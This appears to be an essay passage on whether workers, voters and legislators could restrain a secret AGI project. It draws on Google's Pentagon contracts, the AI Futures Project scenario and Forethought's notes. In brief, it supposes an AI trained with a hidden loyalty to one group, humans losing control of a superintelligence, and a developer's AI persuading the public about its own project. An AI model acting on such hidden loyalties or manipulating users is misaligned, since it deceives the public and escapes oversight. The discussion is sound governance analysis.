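People who work on a project often know about it long before voters do, and they can refuse to continue. The Manhattan Project needed a huge workforce, and a mass walkout would have stopped it, but most of the workers did not know what they were building, so they had no reason to leave.

An AGI project might soon need far fewer people. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for May 2027, OpenBrain's defense contract gives everyone who works on its models two months to get a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, the last because it fears they might talk to outsiders. AI already does so much of the research that losing these people is "only somewhat costly".

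The following month, OpenBrain is running 250,000 copies of its Agent-3 model, and its research would slow by half without any humans. If all the staff went on strike in June, the six months left before superintelligence might become twelve. That would be long enough for several of the past constraints to take effect, but twelve months is an upper limit. By September the humans can barely follow what the AIs are doing, so a strike would slow research less each month. The company has also just removed many of the people most likely to take part.

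The remaining staff still have some influence after their work has lost most of its value. In October the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests by employees. The AI Futures Project does not explain why the White House backs off. Officials may fear bad publicity, or they may need the goodwill of the few people who understand the systems. But staff do not always use their influence to restrain a project. The chief executive they save later proposes a compromise that would let research continue at almost full speed.

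All this assumes that AI automates research before the political fight begins. If the project still relied on a few hundred rare specialists, losing fifty of them could set it back badly.

### Google's staff and the Pentagon

Google employees' achievements since 2018 are evidence of how much influence insiders have. That year they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google decided not to renew its Maven contract and pledged not to build weapons.

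The protesters had changed Google's policy but not the Pentagon's. The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work* reports that the Pentagon continued Maven without Google and that the program has since become central to how America fights. Other suppliers took over the work that Google had given up.

Google's pledge lasted until February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its DeepMind laboratory, co-wrote a post justifying the change by citing global competition for AI leadership. By March 2026, Google was supplying the Pentagon's workforce of three million with AI agents for unclassified tasks.

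On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai in a letter to refuse classified military work. They warned that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*). This would be an even bigger problem on a secret AGI project, where an engineer might not know enough about the system to decide whether to object to it.

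Google signed the deal the same day. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose and gives Google no veto over that use. The contract also states that the models are not intended for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI thinks this wording has no legal force. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

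Fewer people signed than in 2018, but the consequences of refusing had also changed. The Pentagon had cut off Anthropic two months earlier for insisting on limits, and OpenAI had quickly signed a deal for classified work. Google's managers could expect a refusal to anger the government and a competitor to take the contract. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). With that many suppliers, the staff of one company have little hope of stopping the work.

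Several people have since left Google over its military contracts. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a director resigned in June. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he drafted limits for government AI contracts, had legal experts review them, and took his concerns to senior colleagues, but he says Google never evaluated his proposal. Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to work on power grids, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she began a one-person strike, which Google could easily absorb, and used up her sick leave and holiday before resigning in October.

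Google's staff still have some influence, however. The company was among the successful entrants in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, but dropped out after an internal ethics review. Its official reason, the Straits Times reports, was a lack of resources. Objections inside a company can therefore have an effect that its public statements don't reveal.

Staff may have more leverage over frontier AI than they had over drone footage, because few companies can build the best models. If one laboratory is clearly ahead, the government cannot simply hire a competitor to replace its researchers. But the Google case suggests that staff lose this leverage once several companies can do the job.

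### One project or several?

A government could direct several competing companies or merge them into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power.

One of Forethought's reasons is that with only one project, fewer people outside it would have both the expertise to recognize malpractice and a motive to expose it. Physicists at Argonne could challenge the army over Sentinel because they did not work on it. If one project had hired most of the leading AI researchers, voters would have fewer independent experts to turn to. It would also be easier to train an AI with a secret loyalty to one person or group, because fewer outsiders could detect it.

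A single project would work closely with the government, so each would be less likely to check the other. Forethought adds that a pause could become politically harder if leaders had justified the merger as the way to beat China. The project's founders could set rules on transparency and outside access, but later leaders could repeal them. Competing companies have to keep winning customers regardless of such rules.

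A single project might be easier to influence in some ways. Voters would know whom to blame, and Congress could limit one budget and one set of managers without worrying that a domestic competitor would overtake the project. A walkout would do more damage if the government had no other supplier. But the project's researchers might have nowhere else to do similar work, which would make them slower to resign. Forethought does not think a merger is inevitable, since governments can also use contracts and partnerships, as the Pentagon does now.

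The design of the project may matter more than the number of projects. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project could lead to a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it under a temporary agreement. The agreement's expiry date could help the public, as an expiry date helped critics of the phone records program. Foreign legislatures might also get a say they would not have in an American project.

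Forethought has also proposed an international convention that would take effect when AI reached certain capabilities. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while governments drafted treaties. Arms control negotiations usually take much longer. Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in 12 days, but only after almost five years of talks. A one-month pause could work only if officials had already settled most of the difficult questions.

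### Harm at home and fear of China

Opponents of nuclear testing had evidence that outsiders could collect, such as strontium-90 in milk. Outsiders can also measure a data center's electricity and water use, but neither shows how capable or dangerous its AI is.

Job losses could worry far more people than electricity use does, and anyone can understand them, but the project's leaders can postpone them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, officials in May 2027 take some comfort that OpenBrain doesn't plan to release its best models soon, because that delays any job losses. A company that keeps its AI for its own research thus delays the harm that might turn voters against it. But if clumsy AI products spread for several years before anything close to AGI exists, people might already be organized and angry by the time a secret project reached its decisive months.

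Whistleblower laws could lead to earlier disclosure, but they protect some people better than others. California's law on frontier developers protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. Staff on a classified project would depend mainly on federal rules, which let them complain to an inspector general or the intelligence committees but not to a newspaper. A legislator who receives such a complaint may be unable to tell voters about it, as Wyden found with the phone records.

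Fear of China could persuade officials to ignore all of this. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. The leaders also think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, which they consider just as bad. They will build it because that seems less risky to them.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States and China would both be better off if neither raced. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is above one ninth, or about 11%.

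The threshold depends on made-up numbers. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, p would have to be above 50%. But the example helps explain why campaigns for mutual limits have done better than campaigns for one country to stop alone. Voters who want AGI research to slow down may have more success demanding inspections that raise p than telling officials not to worry about China.

A worse rivalry between the US and China would make it harder for the public to influence a secret AGI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect much public resistance to a secret weapon in wartime.

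A project might also use its own AI to win people over. In 1982 the White House had to send officials to colleges and radio stations to argue against the nuclear freeze. An AI could make the project's case to millions of people and adapt it to each one. Opponents could use AI too, but the developer may have the best model and an established audience. In the scenario, 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend by July 2027. A company that makes such an AI could influence how it answers questions about the company's own project.
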